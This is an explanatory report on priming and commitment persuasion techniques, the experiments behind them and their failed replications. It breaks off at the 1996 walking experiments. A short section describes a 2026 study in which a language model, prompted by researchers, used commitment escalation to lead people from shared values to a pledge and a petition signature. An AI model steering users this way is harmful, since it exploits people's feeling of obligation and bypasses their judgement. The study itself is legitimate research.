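# Priming and commitment as persuasion techniques, and their use by AI systems that influence people

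## What priming and commitment techniques are

Priming means exposing a person to a cue to try to influence what they later think or do. For example, a canteen manager might hang a picture of an athlete beside the queue, expecting people who glance at it to pick salad over chips. A commitment technique involves getting a person to agree to something small, so that they are more likely to agree to something larger later. Someone collecting signatures for a new playground might get a neighbour to sign, then ask them a week later to give up a Saturday to help build it.

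Psychologists have studied both techniques for decades, and later experiments have cast doubt on many claims about priming. The techniques matter again because AI systems now talk with very large numbers of people and can slip in a cue or ask for a small agreement as readily as a salesperson can.

### Influence, persuasion and compliance

Influence is any effect that one party has on what another believes, wants or does. It includes the effect of a good argument and of the smell of bread from a bakery door. Persuasion is influence through communication that is intended to change a belief or an action. Compliance means doing what someone has asked, whether or not one's opinion has changed. A man may buy a raffle ticket from a colleague without thinking any better of the raffle, or he may leave a lecture convinced that exercise is healthy and never take any. Researchers who measure only opinions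 therefore do not learn what people would do.

In *Social Influence*, a review of research on compliance and conformity, Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) count even a political advertisement as an implicit request. By their definition, the target of a request always recognises that someone is urging a response. The diner who glances at the athlete has received no request, so priming can influence people without seeking their compliance. It can also accompany a request, as when a charity prints a pair of watching eyes on its collection box.

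Manipulation is a more contested term. A working definition is influence that wrongs a person by getting around or misusing their judgement. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts by whether they stress trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason, and notes that some philosophers doubt a definition is possible. The definitions of priming and commitment techniques therefore do not settle whether a particular use of them manipulates anyone.

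### Kinds of priming

In this report, priming means exposure to a cue that changes how a person responds to something later, without giving them a reason for that response. The term covers effects of very different strengths.

Semantic priming is the best-established kind of priming. To test it, researchers show people strings of letters on a screen and ask them to press a key as soon as a string forms an English word. Most people recognise "nurse" faster when they have just seen "doctor" than when they have just seen an unrelated word. *Priming of Social Distance*, a report of a failed attempt to repeat some newer priming effects, treats this older one as beyond question because hundreds of laboratories have reproduced it. The effect is easier to reproduce because each participant responds many times, with and without the related word, so differences between individuals don't affect the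 comparison. A common explanation, called spreading activation, is that reading a word partly activates the ideas linked to it in memory, which makes them quicker to retrieve.

Behavioural priming is the bolder claim that an incidental cue changes what a person then does. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, describe studies in which researchers showed employees a photograph of a woman winning a race, to see whether they would perform better at work. For the photograph to have this effect, the idea of winning has to stay active well beyond the moment in which "doctor" speeds up recognition of "nurse", and it has to increase effort at a task unrelated to running. Molden (2014), in *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology*, recounts that researchers first studied whether a cue colours how people judge someone else's conduct,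 and that most turned to its effect on people's own conduct only from the late 1990s. Molden warns against treating "social priming" as one phenomenon with one mechanism. The solid evidence for faster word recognition therefore lends little support to the claim about the photograph, and a failed experiment with the photograph casts no doubt on faster word recognition.

Many primes are visible, although priming is popularly associated with subliminal cues, which are too brief or too faint to notice consciously, such as a message flashed on a cinema screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the power of subliminal advertising as almost certainly "wildly exaggerated". In a large share of priming experiments, Molden points out, participants consciously see the cue or even work with it, for example by handling certain words in a puzzle, but they don't notice its possible effect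 on their next response. When people do notice the connection, the effect often disappears and sometimes reverses.

### Kinds of commitment technique

A commitment technique gets a person to agree to a request by first getting them to make a statement, a choice or a small act that is consistent with it. The playground case is an example of the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request that most people grant comes before a larger one. Different people can make the two requests. Researchers count the technique as a success if more people grant the large request after the small one than when they hear the large request alone.

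The low-ball technique obtains agreement on good terms and then makes the terms worse. A car dealer names an attractive price, the customer says yes, and the dealer then says that the price left out something expensive. The customer is still deciding on the same purchase, now at a higher price, whereas the neighbour in the playground example is asked for two separate favours.

Cialdini and Goldstein trace both techniques to a wish to act consistently with one's own past acts, promises and self-image. The neighbour who signed may start to see herself as a person who supports the playground, and staying at home on Saturday would then conflict with that self-image. They report that active commitments influence people more than passive ones, and that public commitments last longer than private ones. They add that the strength of the wish to be consistent varies between individuals and between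 cultures.

In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester first makes a demand so large that most people refuse it, then asks for the smaller favour they wanted all along. Cialdini and Goldstein prefer the explanation that people feel they should answer one concession with another. This is not a commitment technique, because nobody has agreed to anything at the first step. A commitment device, by contrast, is a restriction or pledge that people choose for themselves to help them stick to their own goals, as when a smoker tells friends the date they will quit.

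### Causes and reasons

Some studies have found that being listed first on a ballot gains a candidate several percentage points of the vote. *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* (Doris, 2018) uses this case to distinguish the causes of behaviour from the reasons for it. On this account, a person treats something as a reason only if they are willing to offer it as a justification. Ballot position can therefore cause a vote without being the voter's reason for it, since hardly any voter would justify a vote by saying that the candidate's name came first.

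The same is true of a prime. The diner may have excellent reasons for eating salad, but the picture of the athlete is not one of them, and nobody offered it to the diner as one. Doris thinks people could probably disregard an influence like ballot order fairly easily once someone pointed it out, which fits Molden's observation that primes tend to lose their effect when people recognize that the primes are influencing them.

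The neighbour, by contrast, remembers signing the petition. If someone asks why she turned up on Saturday, she can say without embarrassment that she had already backed the playground. A commitment can thus influence people through their own judgement, and pointing it out may even strengthen its effect.

The strength of the reason a commitment gives depends on what the person undertook. Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment*, start from the usual philosophical conception, in which a strict commitment exists when one person assures another that she will do something, the other acknowledges this, and both know that it has happened. The first person then has an obligation. Unlike a strict commitment, which either exists or does not, the feeling of being committed comes in degrees and can arise without a promise. They borrow the example of two factory workers who smoke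 together at every coffee break. After two or three years, one who fails to appear will probably feel that she owes the other an explanation, although they never agreed to meet.

Commitment techniques can exploit a person's feeling of obligation when there is little or no actual obligation. Signing a petition doesn't oblige anyone to dig foundations, even if the signer feels that it does. The car buyer agreed to a price that the dealer has since withdrawn, so that agreement gives the buyer little reason to pay the new one. The neighbour would have had a real reason to come on Saturday if she had promised to. Requesters may also hide their plan. The neighbour knows about both requests, but she may not know that the collector had the second in mind when making the first.

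### How to read the experiments

Researchers test each technique by comparing a treatment group, which receives the cue or the small request, with a control group, which does not. For example, they might randomly assign 200 people to two groups of 100 and ask one group to sign a petition and then donate, and the other only to donate. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything except the petition.

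If 30 of 100 people donate in the treatment group and 20 of 100 donate in the control group, the difference is 10 percentage points. That is also a 50% increase, because 10 is half of 20. Both figures describe the same result, but the larger one sounds more impressive, so it helps to check which one a study uses.

When the outcome is an amount, researchers often report a standardized effect size. The most common is Cohen's *d*:

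*d* = (average of treatment group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If the treatment group gives £5.50 on average, the control group gives £5.00 and the standard deviation is £2.50, then *d* is 0.50 ÷ 2.50, or 0.2. If donations follow a bell curve, a random person from the treatment group would then give more than a random person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the petition had no effect. At a *d* of 0.5, this would happen 64% of the time. Shanks and Vadillo put the average effect in psychological research at roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so a much larger effect from a subtle cue is worth checking carefully.

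A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a survey found a correlation of 0.2 between the number of small favours people did for a charity and the amount they gave it, people who did more favours would tend to give more, with many exceptions. The survey would not show that the favours caused the giving, since generous people may simply do more of both. Researchers also use *r* to summarise experiments, where random assignment does support a causal reading. In the example with 30 and 20 donors, the correlation between being asked to sign and donating is only about 0.12, so a small correlation can reflect a difference that matters to a fundraiser.

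Chance can produce differences as well. With 100 people in each group, a gap of at least 10 points in either direction would appear about one time in ten even if the petition had no effect. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −2 to 22 points. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in twenty.

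That convention can lead to publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. Suppose twenty teams test a cue that does nothing. On average, one of them will get a significant result by luck. If only that team publishes, readers will see one success and no failures. Publication bias also inflates estimates of real effects, because a small study reaches significance only when its estimate happens to be large. Analysts are therefore suspicious when small studies report bigger effects than large ones. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, will also overestimate the effect unless the analysts manage to correct for the bias.

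Preregistration guards against a related problem, selective reporting. A team that measures ten unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance that at least one will be significant by luck, and it can then report only that one. In a preregistered study, the researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, so anyone can compare the plan with the paper. Shanks and Vadillo cite a meta-analysis of experiments that exposed people to images or ideas of money, in which 62% of the standard studies had positive results, compared with 11% of the preregistered ones.

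Replication means running a study again with new participants. A failed replication with forty people is weak evidence against an effect, since a study that small could easily miss a real one. A failure across many laboratories, with a large sample and a preregistered plan, is hard to dismiss. Defenders of the original finding can still argue that the setting or population differed in an important way, but they should then test that explanation.

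### Language models and system prompts

A language model is an AI system trained on a large amount of text to produce likely continuations of the text it is given. With further training, it can answer questions and hold a conversation, as ChatGPT and Claude do. An operator, such as a company running a chat service, can give the model a role or an aim through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the user normally does not see. The same model may therefore sell insurance on one website and teach chemistry on another.

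Such instructions also suit experiments, because researchers can keep the same model and change only its strategy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies with a control condition this way. One of them, commitment escalation, applies the foot-in-the-door idea within a single conversation: the model leads a person from shared values to a stated intention and then an explicit pledge, so that acting on the pledge seems merely consistent with what they have already said. The main outcome was whether people signed a petition, which measures compliance, not opinion.

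## Commitment experiments and their retests, 1957 to 2026

### Two theories about a small agreement

Most explanations of commitment techniques go back to the American social psychologist Leon Festinger, who published *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* in 1957. Festinger argued that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts clash, and that they try to end it. A smoker who knows that smoking kills can quit, or can decide that the evidence is weak. When an opinion clashes with something people have already done, they usually change the opinion, because they can't undo the act.

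Festinger and Carlsmith tested this in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). Each participant spent an hour on tedious jobs such as turning wooden pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the jobs had been fun. Later, everyone rated how enjoyable the jobs had been, from −5 to 5. The average rating was 1.35 among students who had lied for $1, −0.05 among those who had lied for $20, and −0.45 in a control group who had not lied. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students who took $1 eased their discomfort by deciding that the jobs had been fairly interesting.

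Daryl Bem offered a rival explanation in *Self-Perception* (1967). He argued that people often have only a faint sense of their own attitudes and infer them as an outsider would, from what they have done and in what circumstances. An onlooker who hears someone praise a task for $1 will assume the praise is sincere, but not if the payment was $20. Bem described the experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess the participants' ratings. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the real ratings, although the guessers had no discomfort to relieve.

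Dissonance theory and self-perception theory make different predictions about the neighbour who signs a petition for a playground. If she already likes playgrounds, signing conflicts with none of her beliefs, so dissonance theory predicts no change in her attitude at that point. She would feel discomfort later, if she thought of refusing to help build it. Self-perception theory predicts that signing changes how she sees herself, because it gives her new evidence that she supports local causes. That new self-image could make her more helpful to a different cause, and to a stranger who has never heard of the petition.

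The theories agree that the first act has to be freely chosen. Someone who signs under orders has an excuse that removes the discomfort, and an onlooker would learn little about her opinions from the signature.

Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the Pill*, found evidence that discomfort does play a part. They gave students a pill with no active ingredient, then had them write an essay against their own opinion. Students who expected no side effects moved towards the position in the essay. Students who had heard that the pill would make them tense did not, apparently because they blamed the pill for how they felt. Bem's theory does not obviously explain this result. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and Self-Perception*, argued that self-perception applies to acts close to what a person already believes, and dissonance to acts the person would normally reject. Most small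 requests in commitment techniques are of the first kind, which is why researchers on the foot-in-the-door technique have mostly tested Bem's theory.

### The foot-in-the-door experiments of 1966

Freedman and Fraser (1966) named the technique in *Compliance Without Pressure*, which reports two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a man telephoned housewives, said he was from a consumers' group, and asked eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again with a much larger request, to send five or six men to the house for two hours, free to go through the cupboards and list every household product.

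Freedman and Fraser added two comparison groups to find out which part of the first call mattered. In one, the caller asked whether the woman would answer the questions but never asked them. In the other, he described his organisation and asked for nothing. A final group received only the large request.

In the second experiment, the two requests also came from different people. One experimenter went door to door asking residents to display a small sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. About two weeks later a different experimenter, who did not know what the residents had heard before, asked them to put a very large sign reading "Drive Carefully" on the front lawn. A photograph showed a badly lettered board hiding much of a house.

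| Earlier contact | People in group | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment: a two-hour search of the home** | | |
| Answered eight questions | 36 | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but heard no questions | 36 | 33.3% |
| Heard about the organisation only | 36 | 27.8% |
| None | 36 | 22.2% |
| **Second experiment: a large safe-driving sign** | | |
| Small sign, safe driving | 25 | 76.0% |
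| Petition, safe driving | 23 | 47.8% |
| Small sign, California's beauty | 21 | 47.6% |
| Petition, California's beauty | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

Textbooks usually quote the 76% and the 17%, but the 47.4% is more surprising. Those residents had signed a petition about a different subject for a different person, and were still far more willing than the control group to have the board on their lawn. Neither loyalty to the first requester nor an interest in road safety can explain that. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favour may come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Bem's theory, published the following year, fitted this suggestion closely.

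The groups were small, however. The 59-point gap between the small safe-driving sign and no earlier contact has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37 to 82 points. In the first experiment, the 31-point advantage of answering the questions could plausibly have been as small as 9 points. The group that only agreed to answer did 11 points better than the group with no earlier contact, with an interval from about −9 to 32, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreeing has any effect on its own.

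### Counting the people who refuse

People who agree to a small request are likely to be more obliging than average, or more interested in the cause. An experimenter who makes the large request only to them will therefore find a high rate of agreement even if the first request had no effect.

Suppose 20% of people give blood when a charity asks them directly. The charity then asks another 100 people to wear a badge before asking them to give blood, and 60 accept the badge. Of those 60, 24 (40%) give blood. Of the 40 who turn down the badge, 2 (5%) give blood. In total, 26 of the 100 give blood, so the badge request raised donations by 6 percentage points. If the charity counted only the people who accepted the badge, it would wrongly conclude that the request had doubled donations from 20% to 40%.

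The 40% is misleading because it covers only the 60 willing people, while the control group includes both willing and unwilling people. If refusing a badge has no effect on donating, the 40 unwilling people would have supplied 2 donors even if asked directly. The 60 willing people would have supplied the other 18 of the 20 donors expected from direct requests, a rate of 30%. Wearing the badge therefore raised their rate from 30% to 40%. Since only 60 people in 100 wore it, the gain across everyone was 6 points.

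Freedman and Fraser avoided this error in the sign experiment by counting everyone they had approached the first time, whether or not the person had agreed. They did not report how many had agreed. *The safe-driving sign study*, a Macmillan Learning blog post for psychology teachers, draws attention to the point. Its author had reread the original paper and found it different from what they expected. The 76% who accepted the big sign are a share of everyone first approached, including any who had refused the little sign.

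### Raising the price after a yes

Cialdini, Cacioppo, Bassett and Miller (1978) tested the low-ball technique, taken from car sales, in *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance*. They telephoned 63 psychology students and asked them to take part in an experiment starting at seven in the morning. The control group heard the starting time before deciding. The others heard it only after agreeing, and the caller then asked whether they were still willing.

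Of the 29 students in the control group, who knew the time from the start, 31% agreed. Of the 34 in the low-ball group, who learned it late, 56% agreed, with those who had refused at the outset included in the total. At seven, 24% of the control group and 53% of the low-ball group turned up. Nearly everyone in the low-ball group who had agreed came, so the technique increased attendance as well as agreement. With groups of this size, the 29-point difference in attendance has a confidence interval of about 6 to 52 points.

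In their second experiment, Cialdini and colleagues compared the low-ball directly with the foot-in-the-door by asking students to display charity posters. More students put up the posters after a low-ball than after a smaller favour. The third experiment varied how freely the students had made their first decision. Only those who had felt free to choose kept to it once the request became more demanding, as both Festinger's and Bem's theories would predict.

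The car buyer in the standard example might feel bound to the purchase or to the salesperson. In *The Low-Ball Compliance Technique*, Burger and Petty (1981) distinguished the two by having a different person tell some participants about the less favorable terms. The technique lost its advantage for those participants, but kept it when the same person made both requests, even if the second request was unrelated to the first. Burger and Petty concluded that the target feels an unmet obligation to the requester. The smokers described by Michael and colleagues similarly felt bound to each other.

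Burger and Caputo (2015) reviewed the low-ball research and think three psychological processes are likely to contribute. Besides commitment, they discuss self-presentation, the wish to make a good impression. When a dealer "discovers" another $500 of costs, a customer may worry that backing out would make them look unreliable or short of money. The low-ball can therefore work even on people whose opinion of the car has not changed. The worry about appearances depends on the salesperson being there, whereas a changed self-image would last after the customer left.

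### What makes a commitment strong

Consistency is one of six principles that Cialdini listed as underlying the methods of salespeople, fundraisers and others whose job is to get people to agree. In his popular writing, he says a commitment is more binding when it is active, public, effortful and freely chosen. Each of these conditions is based on separate experiments, few of which tested a sequence of two requests.

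Cioffi and Garner (1996) tested active commitment by asking students to volunteer for an AIDS education project in schools. Some volunteered by filling in a form that said they would take part, others by leaving blank a form that said they would not. The two groups had made the same decision, but 49% of the active volunteers later turned up, compared with 17% of the passive ones. This result suggests that people who tick a box themselves are more likely to follow through than people who leave a pre-ticked box alone.

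The standard source on public commitment is Deutsch and Gerard (1955), who had participants judge the lengths of lines and then hear other people give wrong answers. Those who had written down and signed their first judgement gave in to the group less often than those who had kept it in their heads. Aronson and Mills (1959) studied effort and found that women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than women who got in easily. The evidence on free choice comes from the third low-ball experiment and from the many dissonance studies in which researchers varied how voluntary an act seemed. A large retest has since put those dissonance studies in doubt.

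Requesters rarely meet all four conditions at once. A small request can't demand much effort if most people are to grant it, and pressing a reluctant person makes the choice less free.

### Why the technique can backfire

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, argued that a small request sets off several reactions, which can have opposite effects on compliance. A person who has just done one favour may feel that they have done enough. Other reactions include self-perception, consistency, commitment, the attributions people make about why they helped, conformity, and psychological reactance, the urge to resist when somebody seems to be restricting one's freedom. Whether the technique raises or lowers compliance depends on which reactions a given procedure sets off.

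Conformity makes people more inclined to agree to the next request if they hear that nearly everyone signed the petition, and less inclined if they hear that hardly anyone did. Reactance works against the requester, particularly when a second demand follows so fast that the first looks like a trick. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) looked for this effect in *When Manipulation Backfires*. They made the large request either immediately after the small one or two days later, and had either the same person or a new person make it. In three of the four combinations, people agreed more often than a control group that heard only the large request. They agreed less often than the control group when the same person made the large request immediately, which is also the situation when a chatbot makes both requests in one conversation.

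One test of self-perception is whether refusing a request has the opposite effect to granting one. *To comply or not comply* reports a field experiment that tested this by telephone. Callers asked 30 people to answer 8 survey questions, which almost anyone would agree to do, and another 32 people to answer 50 questions, which almost no one would. A caller for a different organisation then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Compared with people who received only the 30-question request, those who had granted the small request were more willing to agree, and those who had refused the large one were less willing. People seem to have drawn conclusions about themselves from their refusals too.

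The door-in-the-face technique also begins with a refusal, yet it raises compliance. The difference is that the same person makes both requests, so the second can seem like a concession. Researchers repeated the original study 45 years later with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus and found almost the same pattern, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's article *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*.

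Dolinski, a Polish psychologist who has studied these techniques for decades, describes the support for self-perception across hundreds of foot-in-the-door experiments as indirect. Researchers change something that should affect people's self-image and see whether compliance changes too. For example, when Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) paid people for granting the first request, the technique stopped working, possibly because those people attributed their helpfulness to the money. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked students to sign a letter urging the president to help homeless people, then telephoned a few days later about a food drive. Signing the letter made students more likely to help if they had a clear and stable picture of themselves, but not if their self-image was vague.

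That second finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Bem's theory, in which people infer their views from their behaviour because they are unsure what they think. A vague self-image may, however, be too unstable for such an inference to last several days. Gorassini and Olson (1995), in *Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?*, found more direct evidence against the theory. They measured how helpful people thought they were after the first request, and were able to change those self-ratings without a matching change in compliance. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, reviews these disputes and suggests that there may be two foot-in-the-door strategies with different mechanisms. Self-perception is therefore a plausible part of the explanation in some settings, but nobody has shown that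 the technique always depends on it.

### How large the foot-in-the-door effect is

By the early 1980s there were enough experiments to pool. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) found a real but weak average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or one in the wrong direction. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) also found a small effect, with a correlation below 0.2 even under favourable conditions. Burger's 1999 review used a separate, smaller meta-analysis for each process, because an overall average hides the difference between procedures that increase compliance and those that reduce it.

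If 20% of people would grant a large request without a small one first, a correlation of 0.1 means that about 28% grant it after a small one, and a correlation of 0.2 means about 38%. The sign experiment's rates of 76% and 17% correspond to a correlation of nearly 0.6. In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski describe their attempt to repeat the original experiment and write that no later study has matched the size of the effect Freedman and Fraser reported.

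Publication bias probably inflates the pooled figures too, since all three reviews date from before psychologists began to preregister their studies.

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski ran their replication in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the small request significantly increased compliance in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people were generally less willing to comply than before. They connect the results to how closely the procedure resembles everyday life. A telephone survey about soap was a novelty in California in 1966, but by 2013 many people would have learned to treat a stranger's harmless first question as the start of a sales call.

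That explanation is reasonable but hard to confirm with four results, which could differ by chance. Given the replication, the 1966 percentages can't be used to predict what a fundraiser would get today. A gain of several percentage points is a better estimate. The gain is likely to be larger when some days pass between the requests and a new person makes the second one, and in some settings it will be zero or negative.

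### The retest of cognitive dissonance

Dissonance researchers have relied heavily on induced compliance, a procedure in which they get people to argue for something they oppose and then measure whether their opinions have moved. After the early experiments with $1 and $20, most researchers stopped varying payment and instead varied how much choice they gave participants. They reminded some that taking part was voluntary and told others to begin. The procedure's average effect was *d* = 0.81 in a 2011 meta-analysis and 0.51 in one from 2014, both large by the standards of social psychology.

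Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the procedure much more rigorously. They had reason to be suspicious of the older studies, which often had groups of about 20 people and sometimes produced very large effects. The team built on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, in which students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. That experiment had 10 people in each group and a *d* of 2.40. With an effect of that size, a random student from the free-choice group would have changed their opinion more than a random student from the comparison group about 95% of the time.

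Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. At nearly all of the laboratories, students gave their opinions on university policies at least a week before the experiment, so that the researchers could measure change in each person. In the laboratory, the students read that the university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees (or, at two laboratories, another unpopular policy) and wanted arguments on both sides. One group wrote arguments for the rise after the experimenter told them that doing so was "completely up to you" and had them sign a form saying so. A second group was simply told to write arguments for the rise. A third group was given a free choice but wrote about the neutral question of which other policies a future committee should look at.

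The reminder did make people feel freer. Students in the free-choice group rated how free they had felt to decline at 6.50 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9, while those under instruction averaged 4.44. Yet the two groups' opinions of the fee rise did not differ significantly. The free-choice group remained firmly against it, rating it 2.60 out of 9 on average. The analysis of opinions after the essay included 3,822 students, and the team had calculated that about 1,760 would give them a 95% chance of detecting differences as small as a *d* of 0.20 to 0.25 in all their main tests. They would almost certainly have detected an effect anywhere near the size of those in the earlier meta-analyses.

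Students who argued for the fee rise were significantly more favourable to it afterwards than students who wrote on the neutral topic. Writing the arguments may therefore have changed their opinions, but being free to refuse made no detectable difference. Two possible explanations for the more favourable answers don't require any discomfort. People who have to think up reasons for a position may find some of them persuasive, an idea that persuasion researchers were already testing in the early 1950s. Students may also have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

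The failure is a problem for both Bem's and Festinger's theories, which hold that a voluntary act should change a person's opinions more than one performed on instruction. It also weakens the case for free choice as one of Cialdini's four conditions, at least where the aim is to change what someone thinks. Requesters usually care more about what people do, and the low-ball experiment in which free choice mattered measured compliance.

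Selection may have helped to produce the older results. Researchers traditionally dropped participants who refused to write the essay or who slipped in arguments for their real opinion, sometimes around 20% of a group. Vaidis and colleagues point out that these participants tend to have the strongest opinions and be the least likely to change them. Removing them leaves a group that is easier to sway, as counting only badge-wearers did for the blood charity. The new study's main analysis included these participants, and the result was the same without them, so selection can't fully explain the older results.

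The two groups differed in perceived freedom by a *d* of 0.77, and the procedure was at least as careful as those behind the original findings. Defenders of the theory could still argue that the contrast was too weak, because students who had simply received instructions scored 4.44 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale, and many may have thought that they could walk out. But if the effect requires a stronger contrast, it is hard to explain why tiny studies with similar instructions so often succeeded. The replication prompted several published commentaries. Sleegers and other members of the team replied in *When Replication Fails* (2024), reporting that the wider dissonance literature has the same weaknesses, with samples too small to be reliable and little sharing of data or plans. Vaidis described the result more narrowly in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication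 Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, saying that the team "did not replicate the effect of choice on attitude change".

Researchers have also begun to re-examine other evidence for dissonance theory. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, brings together studies of military conscription, research that followed fraternity members through hazing, and new archival work on *When Prophecy Fails*. Festinger and two colleagues published that book in 1956 about a small group in the Chicago area who expected a flood to destroy the world. It reported that the members who had given up most for their belief began to seek converts after the flood failed to come. Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's papers to argue that the group had sought converts before the predicted date and fell apart soon after it, and that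 the researchers who had secretly joined the group had influenced events.

None of this work directly tests the foot-in-the-door or low-ball techniques. Both can succeed even if dissonance theory is wrong, because a sense of obligation, a wish to look reliable or a new self-image would each be enough. But these findings do mean that dissonance reduction is no longer a safe explanation for why the techniques succeed.

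### Honesty pledges

Governments and insurers would like to know whether a pledge, the most explicit form of commitment, can make people more truthful. People usually sign tax returns and claim forms at the bottom, after filling in the figures. Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman (2012) reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that moving the signature to the top reduced cheating. In one of their laboratory experiments, 37% of participants who signed first overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed last.

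They also reported a field experiment with a car insurer and more than 13,000 of its customers. Those who signed at the top of the form declared about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, even though higher mileage means a higher premium. The idea was cheap and easy to apply, and officials in several countries took an interest.

Kristal and colleagues (2020), whose team included all five of the original researchers, then failed to find the effect in six studies. The last was a preregistered repeat of the laboratory experiment with 1,235 people, more than ten times as many as in the original. While preparing their paper, they noticed that the average odometer readings of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by thousands of miles before anyone signed, which random assignment should have made almost impossible.

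In August 2021 Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who write the research blog Data Colada, published *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*. It presented evidence that the data had been faked, a more serious problem than faulty assignment. Real drivers' annual mileage clusters around a typical figure, with a few people driving very long distances. In the insurer's file, the mileages were spread almost evenly from 0 to 50,000, with none higher. The file also contained thousands of near-copies of other entries, in a different font. The journal retracted the original paper the next month. In 2023 the three also reported signs of tampering in the data for one of that paper's laboratory experiments.

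The retraction leaves no good evidence that a signature works better at the top of a form than at the bottom. It does not affect the evidence on whether a pledge works better than no pledge, because the insurance customers all signed the same statement.

Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths, most of them proposed by experts, in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*. They had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they earned money, declared their income and paid tax on it. Players could keep more by declaring less. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of their income that players declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with taking no oath. If none of the oaths had worked, about one significant result would have been expected by chance.

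The best oath cut tax evasion nearly in half, and eleven others had no clear effect. Neither the experts nor members of the public predicted which oath would do best. The players were paid volunteers with small sums at stake, and they declared their income moments after taking the oath, so the effect could be smaller on a real tax return filled in over a weekend. Unlike people who grant the first request in a foot-in-the-door study, these players had promised to do exactly what the form then asked.

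## Priming research and its retests, 1971 to 2026

### From recognising words to judging people

In 1971 the psychologists David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed students pairs of letter strings and asked them to press one key if both were English words and another key otherwise. Students answered about 85 milliseconds sooner when the words were associated, as with "bread" and "butter", than when they were unrelated, as with "nurse" and "butter". A typical answer took a little under a second, so this was a reduction of roughly 9%.

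The usual explanation is spreading activation. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) explains that a person recognises a word once stimulation of its representation in memory reaches a threshold. Reading "nurse" already provides some of the stimulation needed to recognise "doctor".

The effect also appears when the first word flashes too quickly for anyone to see it consciously. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists a 2009 meta-analysis of such subliminal experiments, which measured how fast people sorted or named the next word. The average effect was *d* = 0.80. People can therefore take in some of a word's meaning without knowing they have seen it.

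In 1977, Tory Higgins, William Rholes and Carl Jones extended the idea from words to judgements of people. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes their experiment as the classic demonstration. Participants memorised a few words for character traits while naming colours on a screen. Then, in what they thought was a separate study, they read about a man called Donald who went looking for excitement. Those who had memorised flattering words such as "adventurous" thought better of him than those who had memorised critical ones such as "reckless". Spreading activation can explain this too, because Donald's behaviour fit either description and a recently used word comes to mind first.

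A 2004 meta-analysis found that such trait words had an average effect on judgements of *d* = 0.35, but it did not check for publication bias. In 1979 Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer had students rearrange scrambled words into short sentences. Students whose sentences mostly described hostile acts later rated Donald about 3 points more hostile, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those whose sentences were mostly neutral. When 26 laboratories repeated the experiment in 2018 with more than 7,000 people, the difference was 0.08 points.

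### The walking experiments of 1996

Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, argued that a cue could change what people did as well as what they thought. They drew on William James, who wrote in 1890 that thinking of a movement makes a person more inclined to perform it. If people use the same mental representations to perceive behaviour and to produce it, a word that brings a trait to mind might also start the matching behaviour without the person deciding to act.

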